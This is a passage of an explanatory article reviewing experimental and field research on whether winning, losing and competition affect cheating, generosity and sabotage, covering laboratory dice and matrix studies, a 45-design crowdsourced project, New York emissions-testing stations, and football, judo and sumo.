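Schurr and Ritov then tested whether other kinds of success had the same effect. They asked 38 people to recall either a contest they had won or a personal goal they had reached. Those who recalled a win took 8.89 shekels, and those who recalled a goal took 7.16. According to Scientific American's *How Winning Leads to Cheating*, lottery winners in a study of 51 people did not overclaim. In another study, 44 people answered 20 trivia questions, and the researchers told a random half that they had earned earbuds by getting more than ten right. This supposed success did not lead to cheating either.

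Schurr and Ritov's explanation is that beating other people makes winners feel entitled to more than others. In their last study, people who recalled winning a contest agreed more strongly with statements such as "Things should go my way." But in a commentary, Wu, Blue and Clark (2017) pointed out that the paper never tested whether feeling entitled led people to cheat. They suggested that a rise in testosterone after a victory could also explain the results.

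In *Does competitive winning increase subsequent cheating?*, Colman, Pulford and colleagues (2022) also criticised the design. A group of 23 is too small to show that people who have not competed are honest. They calculated that it would take 34 people to detect even a medium amount of cheating, and 199 to detect a small amount. With 23 rollers, an average of 7.13 is compatible with a true average between about 6.1 and 8.2, so this group might have cheated substantially. The original researchers had also not randomly assigned people to this group or the contest. Colman and colleagues doubted the trivia study too, because the questions were hard and many people must have known they had not answered more than ten correctly.

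These criticisms do not explain away the gap between winners and losers in the first study, which assigned people to win or lose at random. If there were also about 23 winners, honest dice rolls would produce an average as high as 8.75 less than once in a thousand tries. However, the gap does not show whether winning made people less honest or losing made them more honest.

### A larger test finds no difference

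Colman and colleagues repeated the first study with 259 students in Britain, paying 25p per dot. To avoid lying about who had won, they planted two trained accomplices in each session. One deliberately scored zero on the estimation task and the other got everything right, so students won or lost depending on which accomplice they faced. A third group did the same task without competing. In a second experiment, 275 students tossed a coin ten times at home and reported the number of heads. One in 20 of them received £5 for each reported head.

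| | Average taken in the dice game | Average number of heads reported |
|---|---|---|
| Honest average | 175p | 5.00 |
| Winners | 213p | 5.73 |
| Losers | 204p | 5.68 |
| No contest, partner loses if they lie | – | 5.88 |
| No contest, no partner | 203p | 5.31 |

Every group cheated, but the differences between the groups were not significant in either experiment. In the dice game, winners took 9p more than losers, whereas the original gap of 2.4 dots would have been worth 60p. Allowing for chance, the new results are compatible with winners taking from about 13p less than losers to 30p more. An effect as large as the original is therefore very unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

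The second experiment also did not support the entitlement explanation. Winners did not feel more entitled, more confident or luckier than other students, and none of these feelings was significantly related to the number of heads students reported.

In Israel, the partner who stood to lose money had not played the dice game, while the British students could believe that their partner was playing too. This difference between the experiments might matter, because winners may find it easier to take money from someone who has done nothing to earn it. Colman and colleagues reply that, if so, the effect would apply only in unusual circumstances, because people who cheat rarely know that their victims did nothing to earn the money.

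### Losing as the cause

*Does competition make us less moral?* (Isler, 2023) describes an experiment that found the opposite pattern, one of 45 in a larger project on competition and morality. Pairs of people competed in a number-guessing game, then each person played a separate game that measured honesty. Competing had a small, non-significant overall effect (d = −0.1). When Isler's team looked at winners and losers separately, only the losers had become less honest (d = −0.34, by convention between a small and a medium effect).

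Isler called this result exploratory and "yet to be replicated" in the article, which Medical Xpress republished. Exploratory results come from searching the data for patterns, and a researcher who compares enough subgroups will eventually find a difference by chance. The result is therefore a hypothesis to test with new participants.

Colman and colleagues had already compared losers with people who had not competed, and their results do not support the hypothesis. In the dice game, losers took only 1p more, but this comparison was flawed because the people who had not competed had no partner to harm and might have cheated more for that reason. The coin experiment included a group with a partner, and losers reported slightly fewer heads than that group. An effect of 0.34 would have meant about half a head more, which is hard to reconcile with the data. The two teams used different games,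 though, so each team's result could hold for its own game.

### When there is another contest to win

Losers cheat more when they get a second chance to win. Necker and Paetzel (2022), in *The Effect of Losing and Winning on Cheating and Effort in Repeated Competitions*, had 379 people in Hamburg compete in pairs on the matrix task. In each of two rounds, the person who reported more solved matrices earned €7.50 and the other earned €2.50. For the second round, some people faced a randomly chosen new rival, while others faced someone with the same first-round result.

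| Average number of matrices overstated | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First-round winners, random rival | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| First-round winners, against another winner | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| First-round losers, random rival | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| First-round losers, against another loser | 1.1 | 2.4 |

Losers' cheating clearly increased under both kinds of matching. Winners' cheating fell by a smaller amount, and the decrease was significant only when they faced another winner. The change in cheating did not differ significantly by type of rival.

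Part of this pattern would appear even if winning or losing had no effect on later cheating. People who happened to cheat a lot in the first round were more likely to win, and many of them would probably have cheated less in the second round anyway. Likewise, many losers had happened to cheat little and would probably have cheated more the next time. Necker and Paetzel therefore compared people who had behaved alike in the first round. Whether these people won depended on the rival they happened to draw, so the result was close to random. Losing still raised second-round overstatement by about 1.8 matrices compared with winning.

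The increase does not show that losing makes people less honest in general, because losers who were willing to lie had a tactical reason to raise their reports. They had just learned that their first report was too low, and a lie in the second round could still earn them €5. Money did seem to matter, since there was almost no cheating in a small additional test in which all 24 people received €5 per round whatever the result.

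Necker and Paetzel think that some people aim for a certain amount of money or status, so winners can relax once they have reached it, while losers have to catch up. In line with this, people who won and then lost were more satisfied with their second result than other losers were. Necker and Paetzel also suggest that their findings may differ from Schurr and Ritov's because many of the Hamburg winners had cheated to win, and perhaps only an honest victory makes people feel that they deserve more.

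Zhu, Zheng and Hu (2023), in *Psychological constraint on unethical behavior in team-based competition*, also found that losers of one contest cheated more than winners in the next, this time against the same rival. Chinese students had one minute to find four-character idioms in a grid that contained only two. In the first experiment, earlier losers overstated their total by 3.1 idioms and earlier winners by 1.3. In the second, where chance decided the earlier winners, losers overstated theirs by 4.6 and winners by 2.2. Each experiment had fewer than 60 individual competitors, and each difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.058 and 0.057), but the two similar results are more persuasive together than either is alone.

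An organiser who runs repeated contests therefore has some reason to watch the losers, whose cheating is more likely to grow. But winners are no safer, since in Hamburg they cheated about three times as much as the losers in the first round, and the losers only caught up in the second. The evidence does not show whether winners or losers are the greater concern for honesty after competition has ended. The largest direct test found no significant effect on either.

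### Generosity after a contest

The evidence that winning makes people less generous is somewhat better. Moyal and Ritov (2020), in *The effect of contest participation and contest outcome on subsequent prosocial behavior*, ran several online experiments in which people played a quiz-like game and were randomly told that they had won or lost. They then decided how much money to share with someone other than their opponent. A comparison group played the same game without competing.

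| Average amount given away | Imaginary $10 | Real $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Did not compete | $3.36 | 22¢ |
| Losers | $2.97 | 20¢ |
| Winners | $2.37 | 14¢ |

In both experiments, winners gave significantly less than people who had not competed, while losers did not. The difference between winners and losers was significant with imaginary money but only marginally significant with real money (p = 0.06). When Moyal and Ritov gave out the same kind of prize, entry to a gift-card raffle, at random rather than through a contest, those who got it gave about as much as those who did not.

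The effect also depended on how the researchers described the choice. In another experiment, people could take over some of another person's ten translation questions. When the researchers described this as helping, winners took on 2.8 questions and losers 3.5. When the researchers described it as dividing a shared task, winners took on slightly more than losers, but the difference was not significant. A manager might therefore get a fairer split from a recent winner by asking how to divide the work than by asking for a favour.

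*Competition and prosociality*, an experiment in Ghana, found a similar pattern in how much people contributed to a common fund. When winners earned much more than losers, competition reduced cooperation, mainly among the winners, compared with paying people for reaching a threshold. When the pay gap was small, competition had no effect. The rules allowed these winners to keep more for themselves, so their choices are not evidence that they would have lied.

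### Two years of competition in Chilean schools

Laboratory contests last minutes, but pupils and employees may compete for years. *The Persistent Effect of Competition on Prosociality* (Kosse, Rajan and Tincani, 2023) studies PACE, a Chilean programme that guarantees a university place to pupils whose grades are in the top 15% of their participating school. The schools serve poor families, and few of their pupils would otherwise get in. In comparable schools without the programme, about a third of the top 15% gained admission, and only 7% of the rest did. Pupils in those schools needed a good score in a national exam, so beating their own classmates mattered much less.

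In 2016, the government used a lottery to choose 64 of 221 eligible schools to join the programme. The researchers surveyed pupils in those schools and in 64 randomly chosen schools that missed out. They followed pupils who had two years of school left when the programme arrived. Near the end of those two years, more than 5,000 pupils rated how willing they were to help others without reward and to return a favour, and how far they assumed that people had good intentions. The researchers combined these answers into a measure of prosociality.

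Pupils in the competitive schools scored 0.11 to 0.12 standard deviations lower. This difference is small, since a randomly chosen pupil from a competitive school would score below one from a comparison school about 53% of the time. Four years after the pupils left school, the gap was about 0.15 standard deviations on a longer questionnaire, and it appeared in attitudes to both former schoolmates and people in general. *Competition in the Classroom* (2025), the University of Würzburg's announcement of the study's journal publication, concludes that long competition affects personality as well as behaviour at the time.

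That conclusion rests on the 1,018 people who answered the later survey, about a fifth of those in the first one. Kosse and colleagues found no sign that different kinds of people had dropped out of the two groups. They also found no change in how teachers graded or taught. But besides making pupils compete, the programme gave them a realistic chance of university and about two hours a month of guidance classes, so competition may not account for the whole difference.

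Prosociality is also different from honesty. A pupil who stops lending her notes to classmates has become less helpful, but she may still report her own marks truthfully. A pupil who trusts others less may only have become more cautious. The survey had no questions about lying and gave pupils no opportunity to cheat, so the study cannot show whether two years of competition made them less honest.

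The researchers propose ranking disadvantaged pupils across a whole region, so that classmates are no longer each other's main rivals, or letting schools compete as teams. Zhu and colleagues' experiments provide some evidence that teams could also reduce cheating. Students competing in teams of three overstated their results by 0.9 idioms in the first experiment and 1.8 in the second, compared with 2.2 and 3.4 for those competing alone. This may be because one person's lie makes less difference to a team's total.

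## Forty-five experiments on one question

Earlier experiments on competition and honesty differed in so many ways that it is hard to tell why their results conflict. In *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues ran 45 different experiments at the same time on whether competition affects moral behaviour, to find out how much the choice of design matters. Adam Smith thought that markets civilise people, while Karl Marx expected them to bring out the worst in them. In the laboratory, Falk and Szech had found that people were less willing to give up money to save a mouse when they traded in a market than when they decided alone, but follow-up experiments with other designs were inconclusive.

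### How the project worked

The organisers invited teams of one or two researchers with experience of running experiments. Each team decided for itself what to count as competition and as moral behaviour, then planned an online experiment that compared a competing group with a control group. The experiments had to pay real money, deceive nobody, last no more than 15 minutes and need about 400 participants. Ninety-five teams submitted a design. The organisers chose 50 of them by lottery, and 45 of those delivered working software.

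In January 2022, the organisers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and randomly assigned them to one of the 90 groups. In total, 18,123 people finished. Since everyone came from the same pool, participants in different experiments differed only by chance, so systematic differences between them could not explain why one experiment found an effect and another did not. The organisers also analysed all 45 experiments in the same way, then checked the results against the analyses that the teams had planned.

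Every team registered its design and analysis before the organisers collected any data, and all 45 results counted. This avoids a common problem with reviews of published research. If 20 teams test an effect that does not exist, on average one of them will get a significant result by chance, and that result is the most likely to reach a journal. Anyone who averages the published results will then find an effect that is not there.

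*Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) describes another way to bias results, "design hacking", in which researchers try several designs in small pilot studies and run the full experiment only with the most promising one. The 45 teams had less reason to do this because the organisers offered them co-authorship whatever their experiments found.

### Three of the designs

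In one experiment, people spent five minutes solving number matrices and earned 10p for each one they said they had solved. Those in the competitive version also won a 70p bonus if they reported more than another randomly chosen participant. The researchers measured immoral behaviour as the gap between reported and actual scores. The bonus made lying more profitable. If falsely claiming one more matrix raised the chance of winning by ten percentage points, the lie was worth 17p on average instead of 10p. More lying in the competitive version would therefore not show that people wanted to beat each other.

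The slider experiment measured generosity after a contest. People moved sliders on a screen to their midpoints. In the competitive version, whoever positioned the most in each group of 25 won £10, while the control group earned nothing extra for doing well. Everyone then decided how much of 50p to give to a charity. Keeping the money could not help anyone win, so competitors had no tactical reason to give less.

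In one experiment, people in groups of four turned words into numbers for five minutes. Those who competed received symbolic medals according to their rank but no prize money, while the control group learned nothing about how they had done. Each person then received 75p and could raise or lower the other members' payments by up to 22.5p, at a cost of less than a penny. The team used the average change to measure moral behaviour. The set-up resembles the experiment by Charness and colleagues in which students paid to lower each other's scores, except that here people could also raise each other's payments.

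Of these three experiments, only the one with matrices measured dishonesty.

### A small average effect

Huber and colleagues converted each result into Cohen's d, where a negative number means that competitors behaved less morally. The average across the 45 experiments was −0.086, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.144 to −0.027. The p-value was 0.004, below the strict threshold of 0.005 that they had set in advance. The teams' own analyses gave almost the same average (−0.085), but its p-value of 0.008 was slightly above that threshold.

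An effect of this size is hard to notice. A randomly chosen person from the control group would behave more morally than a randomly chosen competitor about 52% of the time, or 54% at the most harmful end of the interval. If 40% of a control group cheated, an effect of −0.086 would mean about 44% of competitors did.

Taken individually, 36 of the 45 experiments showed no significant difference in behaviour under competition at the usual 5% level. Seven showed significantly worse behaviour and two showed significantly better behaviour. If competition never had any effect, chance would produce about one significant result in each direction. The seven harmful effects are more than chance would explain, while the two beneficial ones are much closer to the expected number.

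The non-significant results are weak evidence against an effect, because an experiment with 400 people would detect a true effect of −0.086 only about one time in seven. Detecting it four times in five would take more than 4,000 people, and the maze experiment in Barcelona had 65.

### Why one experiment says little about the general question

The results of the 45 experiments varied much more than they would have if every team had run the same experiment on different people. The extra variation is design heterogeneity, which means that the true effect of competition differs from one reasonable design to another. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the size of the average effect.

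If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about 30% of designs. In about a quarter, it would worsen behaviour by at least what researchers conventionally call a small effect. Two designs picked at random would have true effects in opposite directions about 42% of the time. This could help explain why the results of earlier tournament experiments conflict. Faravelli and colleagues found that their tournament increased lying, Cadsby and colleagues found that theirs did not, and both could be right.

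The uncertainty in a single experiment, as evidence on the general question, combines the random error from drawing particular people (σ) with the variation between designs (τ):

√(σ² + τ²) = √(0.108² + 0.169²) ≈ 0.20

The second term almost doubles the uncertainty. A researcher who ran one of the 45 designs, picked at random, could expect a result between −0.477 and 0.308 in 95% of cases. That range runs from a medium-sized harmful effect to a small-to-medium beneficial one. Recruiting more people would help only a little, because a larger sample reduces the first term but not the second. Even with unlimited participants, the range would be −0.415 to 0.246. With 65 participants, it would widen to roughly −0.67 to 0.50.

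Running more designs is much more effective. Averaging 45 of them divides the uncertainty by the square root of 45, from 0.20 to about 0.03, so the project could detect such a small average effect.

Holzmeister and colleagues calculate how this kind of variation affects the reliability of significant results. Imagine 1,000 hypotheses, of which 300 are true, and experiments that detect a true effect 90% of the time. If the design made no difference, the experiments would confirm 270 true hypotheses and about 35 false ones, so 88.5% of the significant results would be right. If differences between designs double the uncertainty and researchers ignore this, the experiments confirm only about 220 true hypotheses and about 230 false ones, so only 49.2% of the significant results are right.

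The problem arises when researchers draw a general conclusion from a particular design. One good experiment can still show whether a 70p bonus makes people on Prolific exaggerate their matrix scores. An employer would learn more about how a specific bonus scheme affects false sales reports by testing that scheme than from an average over experiments with charity decisions and medals. Isler, whose team ran the number-guessing contest, suggests in an article republished by Medical Xpress that the general question may be too broad to answer without a context.

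Huber and colleagues reply that other researchers have answered equally broad questions with a single design. They also think their own rules probably reduced the variation, since every team had to use an online experiment with real money and no deception. *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests* (2020), an earlier project, supports the view that the problem is not limited to competition. In that project, 15 teams designed studies of five questions about moral judgement, negotiation and unconscious thinking. For four of the five questions, different teams' materials produced significant effects in opposite directions.

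Holzmeister and colleagues analysed both projects together and found that design differences multiplied the uncertainty of a single study by 1.92 to 10.44, with a median of 3.36. The competition project's figures imply a factor of about 1.9, at the bottom of that range. The estimates cover only six hypotheses, so they are a poor guide to how much designs matter in other fields.

### Does the average hide a larger effect on cheating?

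About half of the 45 designs measured cheating or deception. Huber and colleagues grouped the designs by type of behaviour and estimated an effect for each type, controlling for two other features of the contests.

| Behaviour measured | Designs | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating or deception | 23 | −0.132 | −0.216 to −0.049 |
| Donations to charity | 9 | −0.005 | −0.133 to 0.123 |
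| Generosity to other participants | 9 | 0.031 | −0.114 to 0.176 |
| Other | 4 | −0.246 | −0.446 to −0.046 |

The estimate for cheating, −0.132, is about one and a half times the overall average, while the estimates for charity and generosity are close to zero. Pooling therefore probably hides a larger effect on cheating, but not a dramatic one. With an effect of this size, a random member of the control group would be more honest than a random competitor about 54% of the time. If 40% of the control group cheated, between 46% and 47% of competitors would. The most harmful end of the interval, −0.216, is only slightly beyond what researchers conventionally call a small effect.

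The evidence that the four types of behaviour differ is also weak. The p-value for a difference among them was 0.044 with the standard analysis and 0.076 with the teams' own analyses, and neither meets the project's threshold of 0.005. Huber and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and they warn that 45 designs are too few to distinguish reliably between subgroups.

It is also unclear from the size of the effect on cheating whether money or rivalry caused it. Huber and colleagues estimated an effect of −0.095 in the 26 designs where the moral or immoral act could affect who won, and −0.073 in the 19 where it could not, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap would probably be bigger if competitors behaved worse mainly because they lied to win, although the comparison includes acts such as donations as well as lies.

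The estimated effect was larger in contests with no cash prize (−0.163) than in those with one (−0.064). This would fit the idea that people value winning for its own sake, but only ten designs had no cash prize, and the difference was again not significant.

The type of behaviour and these two features of the contest explained only 6.4% of the variation between designs. If the cheating designs vary as much as the others, the true effect in any one of them could lie between about −0.45 and 0.19, and competition would reduce cheating in roughly a fifth of them.

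The variation beyond that 6.4% may still have an explanation. Huber and colleagues cite a simulation in which 23 known choices about how to analyse a dataset determined every result. A statistical model with all 23 choices still explained at most 16% of the variation, because the effect of one choice depended on the others. The effect of a prize on lying may similarly depend on the task, the number of rivals and what people know about their chances. To find out, researchers would have to change one feature at a time, as Conrads and colleagues did with the prize spread.

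### Weaker designs and people who quit

Poorly designed experiments might have produced some of the average effect. Before the data came in, each team rated ten other designs from 0 to 10 for how informative they would be about the question. Huber and colleagues then compared the higher-rated half of the designs with the lower-rated half.

| | Higher-rated half | Lower-rated half |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | −0.043 | −0.132 |
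| p-value | 0.159 | 0.008 |
| Standard deviation of true effects | 0.098 | 0.212 |

In the half of the designs that other researchers rated higher, the effect was small enough to be due to chance, and the results were more alike. This may mean that competition does even less harm than the overall average suggests, though a gap this wide between the two halves would arise by chance about one time in eight. When Huber and colleagues used the full range of ratings instead of splitting the designs in two, they found no significant link between a design's rating and its result. The ratings may also be a poor measure of quality, since the teams judged written plans and not finished experiments.

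Uneven dropout could also have distorted the results, for example if scrupulous people quit the competitive version more often. Overall, 7.9% of competitors and 8.6% of the control group dropped out, not a significant difference. Dropout was significantly uneven in four designs, compared with about two expected by chance. Competition appeared considerably more harmful in those four than in the rest. Without them, the average effect shrinks by about a quarter, to −0.066 (p = 0.029).

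Competition appeared considerably more harmful in those four than in the rest. Without them, the average effect shrinks by about a quarter, to −0.066 (p = 0.029).

### Other people and other rivals

All participants were English speakers on one website, and about 60% came from Britain, the United States or South Africa. Whether the average holds elsewhere depends on how much results vary between populations. Holzmeister and colleagues reviewed 70 sets of experiments in which different laboratories repeated the same study, and found that the choice of population typically added only 8% to a study's uncertainty, far less than the choice of design.

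Krefeld-Schwalb, Hua and Johnson (2025), in *Measuring population heterogeneity requires heterogeneous populations*, objected that any such estimate depends on which populations researchers sample. In their own comparison of several online samples and a laboratory sample, results had varied much more. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Krefeld-Schwalb et al*, accepted that their samples came mostly from rich Western countries. But when they reanalysed the critics' data without inattentive participants, most of the extra variation disappeared. Three samples from Prolific gave very similar results, while samples from other recruitment websites differed more. The average from the 45 experiments may therefore be a good guide to the results of another Prolific study, but a less reliable guide to the behaviour of employees or athletes.

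The experiments also paid an average bonus of at most £1.70, and the rules kept participants anonymous to each other. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that people may care less about beating a stranger than about beating someone they know. Kilduff and colleagues found that Ohio State students lied more often to a supposed student from a rival university, which suggests that who the opponent is could matter. On the other hand, people in a laboratory are less distracted, which makes their behaviour less erratic and could make the same effect look larger when measured in standard deviations.

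## Competition and rule-breaking outside the laboratory

Garage owners, athletes and executives compete for much larger rewards than the participants in the 45 experiments, often against people they deal with for years, and getting caught cheating can end a career. Field studies show how people behave under these conditions. But garages and athletes are not randomly assigned to strong competition, and people who could lose a licence or a job take care to hide their cheating.

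### Lenient vehicle tests in New York

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examines whether emissions-testing stations with more competitors pass more cars that should fail, using 28 million tests at 11,423 stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The stations are private firms licensed by the state, and many also repair cars. This is not a tournament, because stations compete for customers rather than a prize, but a strict station can lose business to a lenient one nearby.

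The test reads a computer in the car that records faults in the emissions system. A mechanic can erase these records before the test, for example by disconnecting the battery. The computer then has to repeat its checks while someone drives the car. A car with too many unfinished checks fails, but a car with a hidden fault can pass if only one or two are unfinished.

The researchers measured competition by counting the other stations within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. The average test took place at a station with 1.6 rivals, and nearly half of the stations had none. They measured leniency by comparing stations' pass rates after adjusting for each car's make, model, age and mileage, the area and the year. A station that passes unusually many comparable cars is probably lenient, although an individual car may pass or fail for many reasons.

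Each additional rival raised the pass rate by 0.089 percentage points. Only 7% of cars fail, so about one in 80 failing cars would pass if one more rival opened nearby. The first rival had roughly three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising up to about the sixth. The pattern held at every radius the researchers used to count rivals, from 0.1 miles to a mile.

Bennett and colleagues estimate that local competition led to at least 39,000 extra passes in four years, equal to about 2% of all failures. The harm may be disproportionately large, because the worst 5% of cars produce about half of all emissions.

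Stations had a reason to be lenient, because customers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the following year. Stations with more rivals were also more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. Servicing and repairs can cost a car's owner more than $2,000 a year, and about half of that is gross profit for the garage, so a regular customer is worth far more than the test fee.

The inspectors themselves had little to gain from leniency. Garages pay them almost entirely by the hour, and undercover investigations have found few bribes. Earlier research by two of the same economists found that inspectors who change jobs adopt the pass rate of their new station, which suggests that leniency is mainly the station's policy. Most laboratory experiments cannot detect cheating that benefits an employer, because the person who lies also keeps the money.

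### Why fixed prices matter

New York State sets the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. A strict station therefore cannot offer a discount to keep customers who want an easy pass. Dewatripont and Tirole expect competition to worsen conduct under these conditions, where prices are fixed and customers prefer the misconduct. The result supports their prediction but does not show that the fixed price was the cause, because the study had no stations that could set their own prices.

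Bennett and colleagues compared stations on either side of the boundary between the two price zones and found no clear difference in how strongly the stations responded to competition. But the $16 price difference is small compared with the value of a customer's repairs, so it probably had little influence on a station's decision.

The result is harder to explain with Thanassoulis's theory about falling profit margins. New rivals could not drive down the price of the test, although they might have made repairs less profitable. The firms in his theory also cheat their customers in secret, whereas a New York station that cheats helps its customer.

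### Could something else explain the pass rates?

Stations near many others might pass more cars for reasons unrelated to competition, such as mechanics who work close together teaching each other how to manipulate the test. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked at 442 stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department or a utility company. These fleet stations have no customers to lose, and they did not pass more vehicles when other stations were nearby.

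The pass rate for fleet vehicles fell by about 0.8 percentage points for each nearby station, when it should not have changed. This suggests that crowded areas differ in some other way, at least for fleet vehicles. If the same difference affects private cars, the main estimate may be too low. The fleets are therefore a less useful comparison group than they first appear.

Another comparison used a rule that was stricter for newer cars. The state allowed cars from 1996 to 2000 to have two unfinished checks but later models only one, which made it harder to hide a fault in the later models. Each rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. This is strong evidence that stations were manipulating the test, although older cars also tend to fail more often, which leaves more room for their pass rate to rise. Comparing only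 the 2000 and 2001 models would have reduced this problem.

Competition also had no significant effect on the pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations when they had alternatives nearby. One would expect this if stations were lenient mainly to keep customers who might leave.

The evidence about new stations is more mixed. Bennett and colleagues argue that new entrants lead the "race to the bottom" because they cannot attract customers with low introductory prices and most close within two years. With each additional rival, pass rates rose about four times as much at new stations as at established ones. But among stations with no rivals, the pass rate was nearly one percentage point lower at new stations. These estimates suggest that a new station would be more lenient than an established one only if it had at least five rivals nearby, and only about 6% of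 stations had that many.

Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove competition caused the leniency, because firms choose where to open. A garage owner willing to bend the rules may prefer a busy street with many customers to win.

### When customers do not want the misconduct

Competition may have the opposite effect when misconduct drives customers away. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) summarises a study that found less corporate misconduct where competition for customers was stronger. Companies that misbehaved went on to do worse in their markets, but the loss was significant only for those under competitive pressure. Companies under such pressure also tended to spend more on safety and had fewer injuries. These findings are too broad to contradict the New York results, which concern one service that customers want performed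 dishonestly.

Bennett and colleagues describe two other markets in which misconduct, though not explicitly illegal, benefits the customer. After a third bond-rating agency entered the market, ratings rose, which pleased the companies that were paying for them. In the other market, competing transplant centres admitted patients to intensive care unnecessarily, making them seem more ill so that they would move up the waiting list for a liver. This is close to a tournament, because one patient can move up only if another moves down. The exaggeration had little effect on patients' health overall, because rival centres also exaggerated and the outcome was much as it would have been if all of them had been honest.

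### Football: a bigger reward for winning

Sport offers clearer tests because its rules sometimes change on a known date. In 1995, Spain's top football league raised the value of a win from two points to three, while a draw stayed at one and a defeat at zero. FIFA, football's governing body, had introduced the change to encourage attacking play.

The new rule changed the value of the next goal. A team leading by one goal now lost two points instead of one if its opponent equalised. A level team could gain two points instead of one by scoring, while a team one goal behind could still gain only one by equalising. The reward for stopping the other side therefore increased most for teams that were ahead.

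Garicano and Palacios-Huerta (2005), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, compared how teams played in the league before and after the change in incentives. Their control group was the same teams' matches in another competition, where the incentives had not changed. If teams had become rougher for some unrelated reason, they should have played more roughly in both competitions.

Teams made more effort to attack but also to obstruct their opponents, so scoring did not change overall. Teams that were ahead used more defenders and allowed fewer attempts on goal. strategy+business' *What the Beautiful Game Reveals about the Dismal Science* reports that fouls and yellow cards (formal warnings) both increased. The change reduced attendance, and teams that played dirtier drew smaller crowds at away games.

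Palacios-Huerta, in *Tras la senda de Galileo*, argues that football is useful for studying sabotage because researchers can see it, whereas employees who undermine colleagues usually do so in secret. This visibility also makes fouls different from most sabotage at work, because a player usually commits a foul in front of a referee and thousands of spectators and accepts the risk of a penalty. Some fouls are just clumsy tackles, but there is no obvious reason why players would become clumsier when a win is worth more.

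del Corral, Prieto-Rodríguez and Simmons (2010), in *The Effect of Incentives on Sabotage*, looked at red cards instead, which remove a player from the match and are therefore much more costly to the team. They compared the last season under the old rule with the first under the new one.

| Red cards per match | 1994/95 (two points for a win) | 1995/96 (three points for a win) |
|---|---|---|
| Team was losing | 0.20 | 0.16 |
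| Scores were level | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Team was winning | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Total | 0.39 | 0.45 |

Red cards nearly doubled for winning teams and fell for losing teams, which closely matches the change in incentives. The overall increase was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for features of each match, such as the teams, the referee and the timing of goals, because the changes for winning and losing teams cancelled out.

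This comparison has no control group, so anything else that changed between the two seasons could have contributed. The researchers also calculated their margins of error as if all the matches in a season might be related. This left only two independent groups, too few to estimate reliably how much of the change could be due to chance.

del Corral and colleagues criticise Garicano and Palacios-Huerta for using the 1998/99 season as their "after" period, because by then FIFA had made tackles from behind punishable by a red card. The criticism loses much of its force if the tackling rule also applied in the control competition, since it should then have affected both. Each study has a strength that the other lacks: one has a control group, and the other compares adjacent seasons with mostly the same players.

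### Judo: a free penalty

Football's rule change increased the reward for winning, whereas a change in judo reduced the punishment for breaking a rule. Judo referees give a penalty called a shido for minor offences such as kicking an opponent's arm away to break a grip. Until 2009, the first penalty gave the opponent the lowest score. The International Judo Federation then abolished that score, so the first penalty became only a warning. A second penalty still gave the opponent the next score up.

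Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter (2012), in *Sabotage in tournaments*, compared all 1,422 fights at the 2007 and 2009 World Championships. The average number of penalties per fighter more than doubled, from 0.46 to 0.99.

| Penalties in a fight | Fighters in 2007 | Fighters in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 42.3% |
| One | 23.7% | 27.4% |
| Two or more | 10.0% | 30.3% |

The share of fighters with two or more penalties grew the most, even though the second penalty had the same consequence as before. Balafoutas and colleagues suggest that fighters broke a rule earlier because the first penalty no longer had a consequence, and then had more time to be penalized again. The average time before a fighter's first penalty fell from 139 seconds to 107. The share of fights decided by penalties rose from 10.6% to 17.3%.

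The comparison group is earlier championships under the old rules. Penalties fell between 2003 and 2007, so the jump in 2009 did not continue an upward trend. But no other group of judo fighters kept the old rules in 2009, so two other explanations remain possible. Referees may have given the first penalty more readily once it no longer affected the score. Referees also penalise passivity, and fighters may have had less reason to attack after the new rules abolished the lowest score, which had rewarded the least successful throws.

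Not every penalty in the data is sabotage. Bending back an opponent's finger clearly interferes with their performance, but a fighter can receive the same penalty for stepping outside the contest area or being too defensive.

Weaker fighters received slightly more penalties (the correlation with ability was −0.04), and fighters received more when they faced a strong opponent (the correlation with the opponent's ability was 0.15). Balafoutas and colleagues warn that workplace sabotage may similarly harm the best performers most. Both correlations were weak, however, so many other things influenced who broke the rules.

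### Sumo: rivals who help each other cheat

Fouls and sabotage hurt the opponent, but in match-fixing the opponent cooperates by losing on purpose, and the victims are the spectators and the other contestants. In *Winning Isn't Everything*, Duggan and Levitt (2002) looked for match-fixing in more than 32,000 bouts between Japan's top sumo wrestlers from 1989 to 2000.

Each wrestler fights 15 bouts in a tournament, and his results determine his place in the official ranking, which determines his salary. An extra win usually moves him up about three places, but the eighth win, which gives him more wins than losses, moves him up about 11. Duggan and Levitt estimate that one place is worth roughly $3,000 a year.

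This jump makes it profitable to trade wins. Suppose a wrestler with seven wins and seven losses meets one with eight wins and six losses on the last day. Winning is worth about $33,000 a year to the first wrestler but only about $9,000 to the second. If the second loses on purpose in return for $20,000, both are better off.

If all the wrestlers were equally good and every bout were honest, 19.6% would finish with seven wins and the same share with eight, but 12.2% finished with seven and 26.0% with eight. On the last day, wrestlers who needed one more win won about 25 percentage points more often than expected. The excess was about 15 points one day earlier and 11 points two days earlier. These figures hardly changed when Duggan and Levitt compared each bout with other bouts between the same two men.

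Wrestlers who need a win might also try harder, but several findings are difficult to explain that way:

- A wrestler who had won such a bout was about 10 percentage points less likely than usual to win the next time he met the same opponent. Those who had lost showed no such dip, and by the second meeting results were back to normal. The first wrestler may have been repaying a favour.
- The extra wins disappeared in three tournaments held when the media were reporting on allegations of match-fixing.
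- They also disappeared when the opponent was competing for one of the tournament's special prizes, and so had more to lose.
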